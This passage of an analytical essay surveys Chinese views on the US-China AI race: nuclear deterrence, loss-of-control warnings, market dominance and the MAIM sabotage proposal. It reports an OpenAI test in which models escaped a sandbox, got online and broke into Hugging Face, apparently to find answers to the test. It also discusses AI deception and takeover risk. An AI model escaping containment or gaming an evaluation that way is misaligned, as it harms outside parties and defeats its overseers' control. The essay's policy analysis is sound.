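Qi Haotian of Peking University makes a less one-sided argument in *人工智能军事应用的中美竞合* (2026), an essay in the same Tsinghua collection as Lu Chuanying's comparison of two roads to AGI. He looks at military AI on three levels. At the tactical level, it speeds up intelligence, drone operations and supply, and the effects of success or failure are usually limited. At the regional level, it lets commanders combine information from every service and strike quickly, so an accident could turn into a battle before anyone understood what had happened.

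At the strategic level, AI makes it more feasible for the stronger country to find and destroy the weaker one's deterrent, which Qi calls both a possibility and a temptation. If the weaker country doubts that its weapons would survive, it faces what he calls, in English, "use it or lose it". In a crisis, it might fire first because it expects to have no weapons left later. This could happen without AGI, and even if the stronger country couldn't actually disarm the weaker one, because the weaker country acts on what it believes.

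Qi suggests that a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first could help. A promise alone would do little to reassure a government that thought its missiles were exposed, since the attacker could break it by striking. It would be more reassuring if both sides also changed how they deployed their forces. China has already made this promise on its own, so the dilemma Qi describes would put pressure on China to break it when it mattered most.

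Qi claims that China and the United States could win the race and still lose their security. He thinks both hope to use the new technology to change the situation in their own favour, so he says this is not a security dilemma, in which two states that want only to keep what they have mistake each other's defences for threats. His view is unusually frank about China and more pessimistic than that of Ding Yi and Jiang, who do call the rivalry a security dilemma. States in such a dilemma could calm each other by proving that they mean no harm, but that would not be enough if both wanted an advantage. Qi still sees room for practical steps, including a channel for checking whether a dangerous AI incident is real.

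### Cai Cuihong's "symbiotic competition"

In *超越“修昔底德陷阱”?* (2025), Cai Cuihong of Fudan argues that AI both pushes countries towards the "Thucydides trap" and holds them back from it. The American political scientist Graham Allison popularised this term for the idea that a rising power and a ruling power tend to end up at war.

Cai argues that AI strengthens power politics because a lead in computing power, data and models can compound and change the balance between countries within years instead of decades. Such a lead is also difficult to measure. During the Cold War, each superpower could count the other's missiles by satellite, but nobody can measure the abilities of a secret AI model this way, so both sides may overreact to a guess. AI-driven cyberattacks could also cripple a country's communications before a war began. She concludes that AI makes attacking more effective and holding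 back riskier.

Three kinds of dependence, however, restrain the rivalry between the United States and China. The chip industry relies on American designs, Dutch machines, factories in Taiwan and South Korea, and Chinese customers. Both countries face dangers that neither can handle alone, such as AI-driven cyberattacks and loss of control. Researchers on both sides also read the same papers and work on the same open software, which gives them a more realistic idea of what the other side can do. Cai calls the result "symbiotic competition", in which the rivals limit how far they go because both need the system they compete in.

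This describes ordinary US-China relations well, but the limits would be weakest in the situation the American argument describes. A government that expected permanent dominance might accept several years of lost trade to get it. Both countries are also trying to depend on each other less, and Cai herself advises China to make its own chips. Beijing can use shared research to judge commercial models, but it learns little from that research about secret software for finding missile trucks. Cai also argues that no country can dominate AI, because different companies and countries lead in chips, models and applications. But a state could threaten China's missiles without leading in all three.

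### Could it actually be done?

Most of the technical evidence suggests that AGI would not make a disarming strike reliable. The political scientist James Fearon argues this in a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*). The attacker would have to carry out an enormously complex operation without testing it in full, against an opponent who could use decoys, move weapons at random, disconnect systems from networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. So even a country with a huge economic and conventional military lead from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear rival.

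Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, disagrees because he thinks cost has protected deterrence more than physics has. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender will run out of money first. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, because so much of that cost is engineers, paperwork and management. The country leading in AI could then afford a large constellation of radar satellites to find submarines and launchers, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

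Pimpale's own numbers do not quite support this. In his example, the interceptor's price falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold drop would only make it as expensive as the missile, and decoys cost less than missiles. He also cites the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend roughly half to two-thirds of their money on research and administration. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall only two- or threefold. The rest of the drop would have to come from cheaper parts and production. Pimpale gives reasons to expect some savings there, such as satellite instruments that sell for over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

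Pimpale also assumes that the lagging country's costs stay the same. If China remained about seven months behind, its engineers would get similar help from AI long before anyone finished deploying the interceptors. China would also see the satellites and interceptors going up. His argument therefore holds only if the lead is much longer than it is now, or if an intelligence explosion also speeds up construction.

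Better analysis of existing data is more worrying in the short run, because China might not notice it. Winter-Levy warns that a sudden improvement in software could open a "window of vulnerability" before the other side adapts. Something similar happened from the 1960s to the 1980s, when the US Navy could track Soviet submarines better than most people realised, though never well enough for a disarming strike. A president who ordered such a strike would also have to trust that the software had found every weapon, and would be risking American cities if it hadn't. These assessments would be of little use if superintelligence produced weapons that nobody has yet imagined.

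### Deterrence that needs constant repair

Except for Liu and Li, these Chinese scholars do not describe an AI lead as an automatic victory, and Ding Yi, Jiang and Qi write about military AI in general, not AGI. They still treat American superiority in AI as a threat to deterrence that China must answer. The two positions are largely compatible. Lalwani and Winter-Levy expect deterrence to survive largely because threatened countries will hide, move and multiply their weapons, so their optimism depends on China doing roughly what Ding Yi and Jiang recommend.

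Measures to protect nuclear forces also carry risks. Launchers that drive faster crash more often, and a government that fears losing contact with its forces may let junior officers decide when to fire. Governments may take these risks out of fear alone. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that deterrence could be undermined if a country merely believes a rival can find its weapons. Karl Mueller, a RAND analyst who contributed to the same collection as Fearon, adds that a country might attack early to prevent a disarming strike that was never possible. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), he and David Frelinger argue that a race driven by the hope of a lasting first-mover advantage would endanger the United States.

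Deterrence also protects only what a country would plausibly risk nuclear war to defend. Even if China's missiles stayed safely hidden, the United States could still use a large AI lead to win markets, allies and many smaller disputes.

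## The argument that the winner could not control what it had built

The fifth step of the American argument assumes that the United States' AI would do what Americans wanted. Otherwise, the country could not use an AI lead to win markets, allies and disputes. Chinese scientists have questioned this assumption for years. They argue that a country might build superintelligence first and then lose control of it, which would endanger its own citizens as much as everyone else. In 2026, Xi Jinping and *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, took up parts of their case.

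Unlike most Chinese replies, this argument could hold even if the American lead were large and permanent.

### The scientists

Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has made this argument in public since at least 2023. That July he told the UN Security Council that AI would pose a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term. He added that nobody had yet given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect people, and that finding one might take decades. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the speech. MIRI is an American organisation that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, and its memo collects only encouraging statements. But Zeng also makes the argument in China, where he told the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 4 July 2026 that the extinction risk had always existed and that people must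 not forget their duty to control AI, according to Guancha's *“AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在”* (2026).

In his People's Daily conversation of January 2026, Zeng said that creating the world's first superintelligence might not require international cooperation, but making it safe for all of humanity would. He thought the usual way of giving a model human values, in which people rate its answers and training favours the kind they prefer, would very probably fail with a superintelligence. He hoped instead that such an AI could develop its own moral intuition and empathy. It was better, he said, to slow down slightly and make AI safe than to lead humanity into a danger from which it could not recover. China Daily printed an English version, *Superintelligence development* (2026), under the headline "Better slow than sorry", with a note that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's.

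Zeng's case rests mainly on the lack of a known solution. In April 2026 he told a panel with Senator Bernie Sanders that there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough. That is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that the winner would lose control. His remedy is at least as uncertain as the method he rejects, since nobody knows how to check whether an AI's empathy is real. If a solution may take decades, slowing down "slightly" would not be nearly enough.

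Other scientists share the worry. Andrew Yao, the Turing Award winner, warned in June 2025 that large models would deceive people once the models became intelligent enough. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who sat on the panel with Zeng, complained that existing agreements on AI were fragmented and less effective than they should be. Yao, Xue and Zeng all help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association.

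Few of these scientists want to stop AI development. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of AI, signed a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, but later said the answer to a sharp spear was a stronger shield, not a blunter spear. Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety and ability to advance at the same rate. He calls this the "AI-45° Law" because a graph of one against the other would rise at 45 degrees. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that scientists made most of these statements in Chinese, to Chinese audiences, and did not promote them abroad. The statements are therefore unlikely to be a trick to make foreigners slow down. The essay also notes that Huang's academy has not produced much safety research.

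### From an ambassador to Xi Jinping

Officials were using similar language by 2023. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the same Security Council briefing that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse", and that people must always be able to press the stop button. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang linked the danger to rivalry, saying at Davos that if "reckless competition among countries" continued, the world would meet a "gray rhino", an obvious threat that everyone ignores.

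At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi said that AI was advancing at "a staggering speed" and that "we must" therefore "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to the English text that MIRI quotes. He also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control".

Officials now have to take loss of control seriously because Xi mentioned it. But the phrase is broad enough to cover both an AI agent that deletes a company's files and a superintelligence that takes over the world. Xi also did not want AI to develop more slowly. In the same speech, he compared it to a swift horse that should run both fast and steadily. Two days later, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), explained that AI development would stagnate without speed and be reckless without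 stability.

An accident at OpenAI soon gave Party writers an example. The company was testing how well two of its models could hack, with relaxed safeguards and no internet access. The models found a security flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, apparently to look for material about the test. Zhong Yan (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary for *Qiushi*'s website, compared them to a pupil who climbs out of an exam and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers. Zhong blamed America for leaving AI to the market, and wrote that more and more people saw loss of control as a real risk. One accident at one company is weak evidence against a country's policy, and Zhong did not name a Chinese rule that would have prevented it. The commentary also firmly rejected giving up AI development.

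After several heads of American AI companies called for a slower pace, Trump answered that whoever wins the AI race "wins". Chen (2026) responded in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, a Global Times report of 14 September with a section headed "A 'winner' cannot escape safety risks". Chen wrote that declaring a winner would clearly not make the shared risks disappear.

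Neither of the two experts Chen quoted explained why a winner would lose control of its AI. Xin Qiang of Fudan University argued that America's fear of losing its lead was pushing safety aside, and that a winner-takes-all approach would make common rules harder to agree on. Ma Jihua, a technology analyst, mostly said that the United States could not hold China back.

On the same day, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun complained of "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". He was answering Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had argued that democracies should slow down only as far as they could without losing their lead over China. Guo's complaint does not necessarily contradict Xi's warning in July, because Beijing can accept that the danger is real and still object when an American gives it as a reason to keep China behind.

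### What *Qiushi* published

The strongest warning appeared on 16 November in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), published in the 22nd issue of *Qiushi* for 2026. Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models were already showing signs of breaking away from human constraints. During an intelligence explosion (智能爆发), AI might develop goals that differed from what people expected, and might even create major safety risks "threatening human survival" (威胁人类生存). Qing Yuan argued that no single country's controls or emergency response could cope with such dangers.

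The journal gave no title or institution for Qing Yuan, so the name may be a pen name. The July issue had carried *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology forever remain a tool of humans") under the pen name Wen Ping (2026).

jacquesthibs translates 智能爆发 as "intelligence explosion" but reports that some Chinese readers take it as the looser "intelligence burst". 爆发 is the ordinary word for a volcano erupting or a war breaking out. The word for a bomb going off is 爆炸, so 智能爆炸 would have been a more literal translation of the English term. On the looser reading, Qing Yuan may have meant only the present surge in AI.

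The rest of the article supports the stronger reading. Qing Yuan wrote earlier in it that advanced agents already showed signs of continuous self-evolution, and that older assessment methods could not predict the limits of their abilities. An AI that improves itself, becomes unpredictable and develops its own goals is very close to what Western writers mean by an intelligence explosion that goes wrong. The looser reading would not make the warning milder, because if the present surge could threaten human survival, the danger might be nearer.

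Matt Sheehan's judgment that no outlet with this much authority had used stronger language on existential risk seems fair. But there are several reasons not to treat the sentence as a change of policy.

Qing Yuan's article raised the threat to human survival at the end of a paragraph that first dealt with faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The proposed remedies were mild for such a threat. Qing Yuan wanted countries to begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, and to leave industry reasonable room to experiment. The article did not call for slower development.

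Qing Yuan repeated Xi's formula about laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, as Zhong Yan had done in July, and both ended it with the phrase about keeping AI under human control. The repetition suggests that these parts are settled. The warning about human survival goes further than Xi's formula, and the journal seems to have added it.

*Qiushi* has also published articles with a different emphasis. In May, Yu Xiaohui (2026), who heads a research academy for the communications industry, wrote in *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* that Xi considers faster AI development a strategic question for China. His article was a more typical statement of Beijing's priorities.

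The argument that no country can manage the danger alone also suits Beijing, which wants the UN and its own new AI organisation in Shanghai to write the rules. Qing Yuan went on to criticise export controls and exclusive groups of countries. But Qing Yuan also warned *Qiushi*'s readers, who are mainly Party officials, that they might all die. An editor who wanted only a diplomatic argument could have chosen one without that warning.

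### Chinese doubters

Other Party writers have played down the danger. In June 2026 *Red Flag Manuscripts*, a sister journal of *Qiushi*, published Yang Jianlei's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*. Yang wrote that AI was not a mysterious "digital life" and had no will of its own. In Yang's view, both panic about machines replacing people and the belief that algorithms can solve everything could lead to strategic misjudgement. A country that panicked might fall behind needlessly.

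In *读懂人工智能的“千里马之喻”*, published in People's Daily on 7 September, Gu Yekai (2026) discussed Xi's comparison of AI to a horse. Gu wrote that AI has no consciousness, so whether it does good or harm depends on who uses it, how and for what. But he warned that a horse without reins could run wild, and that measures against loss of control must keep up with the technology.

The OpenAI accident shows that an AI can do harm without consciousness or malice. The researchers had not set out to attack Hugging Face, but the models broke in because it was a way to reach their goal. Zhong Yan explained this using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that turns the whole Earth into paper clips because it was given no other goal.

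Some people suspect the motives of those who give the warnings. In *人工智能的危险究竟会有多大？*, Fang Shimin (2026), a Chinese science writer who lives abroad, repeats a joke by the head of Hugging Face that AI companies talking about the dangers of AI are like an air-conditioner salesman talking about global warming. But a warning can be true even if the person giving it profits from it. Fang calls human extinction by superintelligence science fiction, but he thinks a disastrous loss of control is becoming more likely, because companies want their models to improve themselves without human help.

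Priorities also differ. *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, a 2026 Straits Times column, argued that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart, which fits the order in which Qing Yuan listed the dangers. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang, 2026) found that calls for a slowdown met scepticism more than rejection among Chinese technology and policy people, much as they did in the United States.

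### When a shared danger is a reason to hold back

Suppose the scientists are right that the winner might lose control. A government would still need further reasons not to race.

It would first have to believe that racing makes the danger worse. The usual argument is that a company that fears a rival has less time to test its models. Xin Qiang thinks this is already happening in Washington, and there is some evidence for it. On 13 September Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that Congress would not lead the way in regulating AI safety, and stressed that America must not lose its edge over China.

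Tang Shiqi, dean of international studies at Peking University, suggested another reason in *作答人工智能发展的时代之问* (2026). Tang thinks that AI mirrors humanity, so the deceit, hatred and war in human relations are bound to enter its thinking. This is speculative. A more practical version of the argument is that rival armed forces would deliberately train AI to deceive and attack, which would make it more dangerous if it escaped their control.

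Aschenbrenner answered that a big lead leaves time for caution. If careful work takes four months, a country seven months ahead can do it and still finish first. But this works only if the leading country knows how far ahead it is and is willing to use most of its lead for careful work. A government that thinks its lead will bring world domination will find it very hard to give up most of that lead.

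The other side's behaviour matters too. In the table below, which uses invented figures, an AI project that hurries has a 15% chance of losing control, and a careful one has a 3% chance.

| Who hurries | Chance of disaster if only the first project to finish is dangerous | Chance of disaster if each project can fail separately |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries | 15% | 28% |
| One country | 15% | 18% |
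| Neither | 3% | 6% |

If only the first superintelligence matters, a country that slows down alone gains nothing. Its hasty rival finishes first, so the danger stays at 15% and the careful country loses the race. This assumption may better describe an intelligence explosion, because the first superintelligence might escape or, if its owners kept control, help them stop later ones from escaping. If each project can fail separately, as seems likelier with accidents like OpenAI's, a country that slows down alone reduces the danger for everyone but falls behind. In both cases, the danger falls most when both countries hold back.

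People on each side use the other's behaviour to excuse their own. Thompson often hears Americans reason that they cannot slow down unless China does, and that China won't. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, made a similar argument about companies in a blog post that spread widely in China in September (translated in Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). If he stopped working or sabotaged a model, he wrote, other companies would still develop theirs, so he had no choice but to join the "cruel arms race". Liu worried less about AI escaping than about losing his job and about a few companies hoarding the best AI. He said he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share it.

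Xi and Trump have so far given each other little reassurance. When they met in Shenzhen in November, Xi urged the two countries to deal with AI's dangers together, but Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Even a government that accepted every number in the table might choose to race. Global Times' heading that a winner cannot escape the risks is true, but if the chance of disaster is 15%, the winner has an 85% chance of keeping control and, if the rest of the American argument is right, gaining enormously. The country in second place has much worse prospects, because it would share in any disaster and otherwise be dominated by the winner. It therefore has more to gain from an agreement to slow down. China is behind, so Americans have some reason to suspect its motives when it warns of shared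 danger, though the danger would be the same if China were ahead.

### The cost of accepting an intelligence explosion

The *Qiushi* article makes other Chinese replies harder to defend. Some officials say that the leader's rivals will always catch up, and some scholars expect a long contest that factories and wide use of AI will decide. Both views assume that an intelligence explosion will not happen, or will happen slowly. If Qing Yuan meant the term in its full sense, a Party journal has now accepted that one might happen.

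Someone who accepts this can still reject the American conclusion, but their case then depends much more on the winner being unable to control its AI. If somebody found a way to control it, being first could be worth almost anything, to China as much as to the United States. The article therefore gives a Chinese planner reason both to negotiate and to build AGI faster.

Several Chinese AI companies are working on self-improvement, which Tencent's chief AI scientist has called "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. If so, they may expect self-improvement to produce a better product rather than a system that could escape their control.

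Timing is also a problem for Qing Yuan's own proposals. The article criticizes countries for often taking years to agree on a single technical standard. It recommends building trust through easy projects before trying harder ones, but an intelligence explosion might be over in months.

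## Chinese analysts who accept that the race could be decisive

Several Chinese writers now argue that losing the AI race would do China serious and lasting harm, though few say in public that a country that came second in an intelligence explosion might never get the chance to recover. These writers differ in how much of the American premise they accept.

The full premise is that the first country to build AGI will rule the others permanently. A weaker claim is that the loser will suffer lasting weakness, growing more slowly, losing markets and friends, and having less to spend on its armed forces, but will still govern and defend itself. An even weaker claim is that AI is a "commanding height" (制高点), one of several technologies in which a great power needs a strong position. Only permanent rule over the others amounts to a decisive strategic advantage. Fear of lasting weakness is a good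 reason to keep up with the leader, but not necessarily to reach AGI first.

### The "knockout game"

On 8 July 2026 Huang Ping published *中美AI差距仍在扩大，但这是一场中国不能出局的淘汰赛* ("The China-US AI gap is still widening, but this is a knockout game in which China must not be eliminated") in GBA Review, a social media account run by a policy institute in Shenzhen. The South China Morning Post covered it the next day in *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game' China cannot afford to lose* (Zhou, 2026). Huang's university and institute posts show that he is the same Huang Ping who advised China in 2025 to concentrate on going "from 1 to 10".

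Huang wrote the essay in response to two American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, released on 27 June. He accepted that Chinese models had nearly caught up on tests, citing a Stanford University estimate of a 2.7% gap. But he thought those tests mostly measured reasoning, whereas Fable 5 was outstanding at carrying out tasks. It could break a long job into parts, use software, deal with problems and carry on until it had finished. He wrote that the American lead in this kind of work was growing.

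His evidence was mostly that expert users, including himself, were amazed. That shows a gap but not a trend, because a new American model usually looks far ahead of Chinese models released months earlier. Kimi K3 came out later the same month, and the measured lag had been fairly steady. Huang was right, though, that a small difference in test scores can hide a large difference in usefulness.

He named two signs of defeat. One was that Chinese AI would have almost no share of the world market, which he said was already true of Chinese internet companies. The other was that foreign technical standards would exclude China. He was worried about Pax Silica (硅和平), an American-led technology alliance that had grown from seven countries to 24 in half a year.

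Huang expected an American monopoly to reinforce itself. Countries that relied on American AI would send their data to the United States, and the data would improve American AI, which would make it harder to leave. He called this "digital imperialism". China would still have its own AI, but probably only China and America's enemies would use it. Other countries would gradually move to the American system because it offered them more, not out of hostility to China. Chinese companies would lose the most profitable foreign markets, and China might fall into the "middle-income trap", in which growth stalls before a country becomes rich.

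Huang considered Taiwan the most important reason China must not lose the race. In his view, a peaceful settlement on Beijing's terms depends on China's overall strength, especially in technology and the economy. Slower growth would leave less money for modernising the armed forces and make supporters of Taiwanese independence more confident. Each of these effects would take years, and Huang did not predict that American AI would suddenly defeat the Chinese military. He concluded that China should reform, not that it should act before it grew weaker.

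Huang's "knockout" is much closer to lasting weakness for China than to permanent dominance by the United States. His account of defeat does not mention AGI, self-improving AI or the loss of China's nuclear deterrent. In his scenario, the United States would dominate most of the world through markets and standards, while China would remain outside the American system with its own government, army and technology.

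The self-reinforcing monopoly is the least convincing part of the argument. It requires user data to improve American models faster than rivals can improve theirs by other means. But DeepSeek trained R1 to reason using problems whose answers a computer could check, not data from millions of customers. The comparison with internet companies also weakens Huang's argument, because China's economy kept growing even though, he says, Chinese internet companies had hardly any of the world market. His best reply is that AI, like electricity, affects every industry, so exclusion would do far more harm.

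### What changed after 2025

Huang already thought the stakes were high in his earlier essay, from 2025, which accused Washington of wanting to turn AI into a new kind of "colonial" tool. But he thought the two countries had reached a stalemate. He wrote that they were in the same technological generation, that neither could soon overwhelm the other, and that "direction matters more than speed". By July 2026 he no longer thought China could count on a stalemate.

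Huang also changed his explanation of China's weakness in basic research. In 2025 he blamed Chinese tradition. In 2026, Zhou reports, he blamed state universities and institutes for judging researchers by rigid bureaucratic measures, which a government can change far more easily than tradition. He wanted leading companies in each branch of AI to take over the training of researchers and most of the basic research. He also wanted China to keep most of its resources on open models, which he saw as the most direct way to prevent an American monopoly.

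Huang wanted difficult reforms, which gave him a reason to make the alternative sound terrible, but he may still have been sincere. His distrust of state-run research was already evident in 2025, and he later developed the argument in other articles.

A week later he argued that Chinese AI had won the battle of "good enough and cheap" but not the battle to be strongest, according to Sinification's *Advantage Does Not Equal Victory* (2026), a digest of Chinese policy debates. He thought Washington could do far more to keep Chinese AI out of American and allied markets, but had so far chosen not to. He advised getting open Chinese models into as many countries as possible before Washington did so, and resisting limits on foreigners' access to the best of them. Chinese regulators were considering such limits, according to a Reuters report of 7 July cited in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*.

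By September Huang was recommending concessions. In *从G20看中美AI谈判* (Huang, 2026) he compared two meetings of G20 ministers in North Carolina. The innovation ministers, including China's, agreed on AI principles that the United States had proposed. At the finance meeting, only China opposed passages on supply chains and "non-market policies". Huang concluded that the United States was less isolated than many Chinese people thought, and that most countries would lean towards it if they had to choose.

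He attributed this partly to fear of China's size. A Chinese company that sells a country an AI model may also supply the servers, power equipment, cloud service and devices, which leaves no work for local firms. American companies keep the most valuable parts of the business but often leave local partners some of the rest. He therefore wanted China to leave some of the business to local firms and share more of the profits.

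Huang's September essay weakens the argument of his July one. In it, he wrote that other countries wanted "manageable dependence", which means not relying on a single supplier. Brazil, for example, was trying to use both American and Chinese technology. Governments that think this way have a reason to keep a Chinese alternative available, so an absolute American monopoly is less likely than he had suggested. Concessions such as sharing profits with Brazil also make sense only if the danger is exclusion from markets, because they would do little to protect a country from a rival with permanent military dominance.

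### Li Yan after Mythos

Li Yan of CICIR changed his emphasis even more sharply. In December 2025 he wrote that no country could monopolise AI and that the contest would be a protracted war. In June 2026, by then running the office of CICIR's president, he published *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026), which also appeared in English on China-US Focus. Anthropic had limited its Mythos model to selected partners, including the American and British governments. Li Yan called the newest models a "generational leap" and wrote that they gave the leaders "a near-monopolistic form of digital sovereignty".

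Li Yan, a scholar at the state security ministry's think tank, wrote that a complete blockade of advanced models, computing power and technical standards would gravely threaten China's national security. If the best AI can find and exploit flaws in banks, power grids and military networks, a country without it may be unable to defend its own.

However, he did not say that the monopoly would last. He also described Mythos as a chance for China to break Western monopolies and show that it could govern AI better, and he criticised Western "zero-sum thinking". He feared that the Americans would shut China out, a concern about policy as much as technology. His conclusion that China needs technology it controls has long been official policy, and alarm over the American model gave him a good occasion to repeat it.

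Tang Jie of Zhipu was much less worried. According to ChinaTalk, he told Elon Musk on X in June that China would have a model as good as Mythos before the end of the year. If he was roughly right, the near-monopoly would last less than a year. An attacker could still do great damage to Chinese networks in that time, but it is not clear that this would be long enough to dominate China.

State media also praised American models. In August, Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account of the state broadcaster, credited Anthropic with "astonishing technical capabilities". This was praise for one company's products, and it doesn't imply that the United States will win the race.

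### First movers and generation gaps

Chinese writers often use the terms 先发优势 (first-mover advantage), 代差 (generation gap) and 赢者通吃 (winner takes all) for leads that a rival can overcome, even though the terms seem to imply something close to the American argument. In *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思* (March 2025), Wang Xingfu, a philosopher at Fudan University, attributed America's long control over the direction of AI to its first-mover advantage and its capital, but he did so to explain how badly DeepSeek had shaken that control. A People's Daily Online comment, *开源筑基，中国AI加速迈向“生态引领”* (2026), mentioned a generation gap only to say that China had closed it.

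Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao came closer with "winner takes all", but they were writing about military technology in general, not about AGI.

Language about commanding heights is much more common. Gao Wen used it in People's Daily, and the business magazine Caixin called AI the "ultimate arena for great power competition" in *The U.S.-China AI Competition Has Entered Deep Waters* (2026). The commentary credited America with an early-mover advantage but advised readers to look beyond momentary leads. An essay reposted on Sina, *人工智能的论持久战* (2026), opens by arguing that whoever masters AI will gain in science, industry, military security and international rule-making, but its title borrows Mao's phrase about protracted war.

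Shen Yujing and Dong Jimeng (2026), two researchers at Renmin University's Chongyang Institute, went further in *前沿大模型差距仅2.7%!中美AI竞争已并跑*, writing that seizing the opportunity of AI directly determines a country's place in future global competition. They then used the same 2.7% figure as Huang to argue that China was already running level with the United States. Because they see the race as nearly even, they can treat it as hugely important without being alarmed, and they called for healthy competition and practical cooperation.

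### How widely people hold each view

The commanding-height view is the most common and has the most authority behind it. Xi's remarks about gaining the upper hand in AI fit it, as does much Chinese economic writing. In *Economic Daily*, a state newspaper, Zhang Xiaojing and Li Hui warned in October that China could not be secure while others controlled its advanced chips and basic software, but also that a country working in isolation could not stay ahead. Their argument supports investing heavily while remaining open to foreigners, and it would apply almost as well to other technologies, such as aircraft engines.

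Some serious analysts fear lasting weakness, but it is hard to tell how many. In July Zheng Yongnian, a well-known political scientist, wrote that American dominance in AI was growing even as America declined in other ways, according to Sinification. He mocked the claim that China was only days behind, which he said flattered Chinese vanity and helped Americans raise resources. But Zheng is the dean of Huang's school and published in the same outlet, so their views should not be treated as independent. Da Wei of Tsinghua University was more cautious, and thought technology might make America stronger again but did not expect its old world order to return.

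China's history may make this fear more widespread than the number of essays suggests. *What the West misses when it judges China's dogged AI pursuit* (2026) reports that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said in September that China had missed the industrial revolution, suffered a century of humiliation, and had "absolutely no intention of missing it again". He admitted that he was guessing at China's motives. If he guessed correctly, the lesson is about being left out rather than being second, and China eventually recovered even from being left out.

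At a conference in Malaysia, Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Beijing think tank, said that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance" (quoted in *AI becomes the new arms race*, 2026). The promise suggests that Gao, who doesn't speak for the government, thinks such dominance is possible but that China can prevent it.

None of these writers clearly argues that the first country to reach AGI would dominate permanently. Some of their colleagues reject the idea of a decisive race altogether. Zhu Songchun, who directs the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, described the "AGI race" as a grand story that had drawn the world's capital to the United States. He wants AGI but thinks China should stop following the American account of how to build it. He still expects the United States to keep an advantage,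 because its data centres will remain after the investment bubble bursts.

State newspapers also deny that one country could win. A People's Daily commentary in August said American barriers could not stop Chinese AI from spreading. In November Hu Dingkun wrote in *Science and Technology Daily* that no single country or company would dominate. He noted that an American start-up had trained its newest open model partly on reasoning produced by Kimi K3. But a government that privately feared permanent dominance might say the same things, since admitting the fear would discourage its own companies and encourage Washington.

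Beijing's behaviour is not much more revealing. Hu also reports that Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so the authorities had not stopped a leading Chinese company from giving its best model to foreigners. A state that expected AGI to bring permanent dominance would be unlikely to allow this if it were ahead. But a country that is behind loses little by giving models away and takes customers from the leader, whatever its government believes about AGI.

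## Chinese responses to proposals for deterring or sabotaging superintelligence projects

If Beijing did expect American AGI to bring permanent American rule, it could try to stop the Americans from finishing as well as trying to catch up. The sixth step of the American argument is similar, holding that Washington should race or stop China. Since 2025 several Americans have worked out what a policy of stopping a rival might involve. Their proposals depend heavily on how Chinese leaders would react, but Chinese writers have said very little directly about the proposals.

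### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, a state would be discouraged from seeking dominance through AI because it could expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

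The reasoning is that a state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence has a reason to sabotage the project early, because it is in danger whether or not the rival keeps control of the AI. The rival may gain overwhelming power, perhaps enough to overcome nuclear deterrence, or it may lose control of an AI that then threatens everybody.

The watching state would begin with espionage and could then move on to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, and finally physical attacks on data centres. Each step would show how seriously the state took the danger and leave some time to negotiate before the next. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that AI projects are easy targets because the best models need data centres too big and hot to put underground easily, and most AI companies have poor security.

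The name recalls Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War situation where each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a first attack. But under MAIM the attack comes first. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses Cold War logic by making a first strike the policy, when nuclear peace had rested on neither side being able to gain from one.

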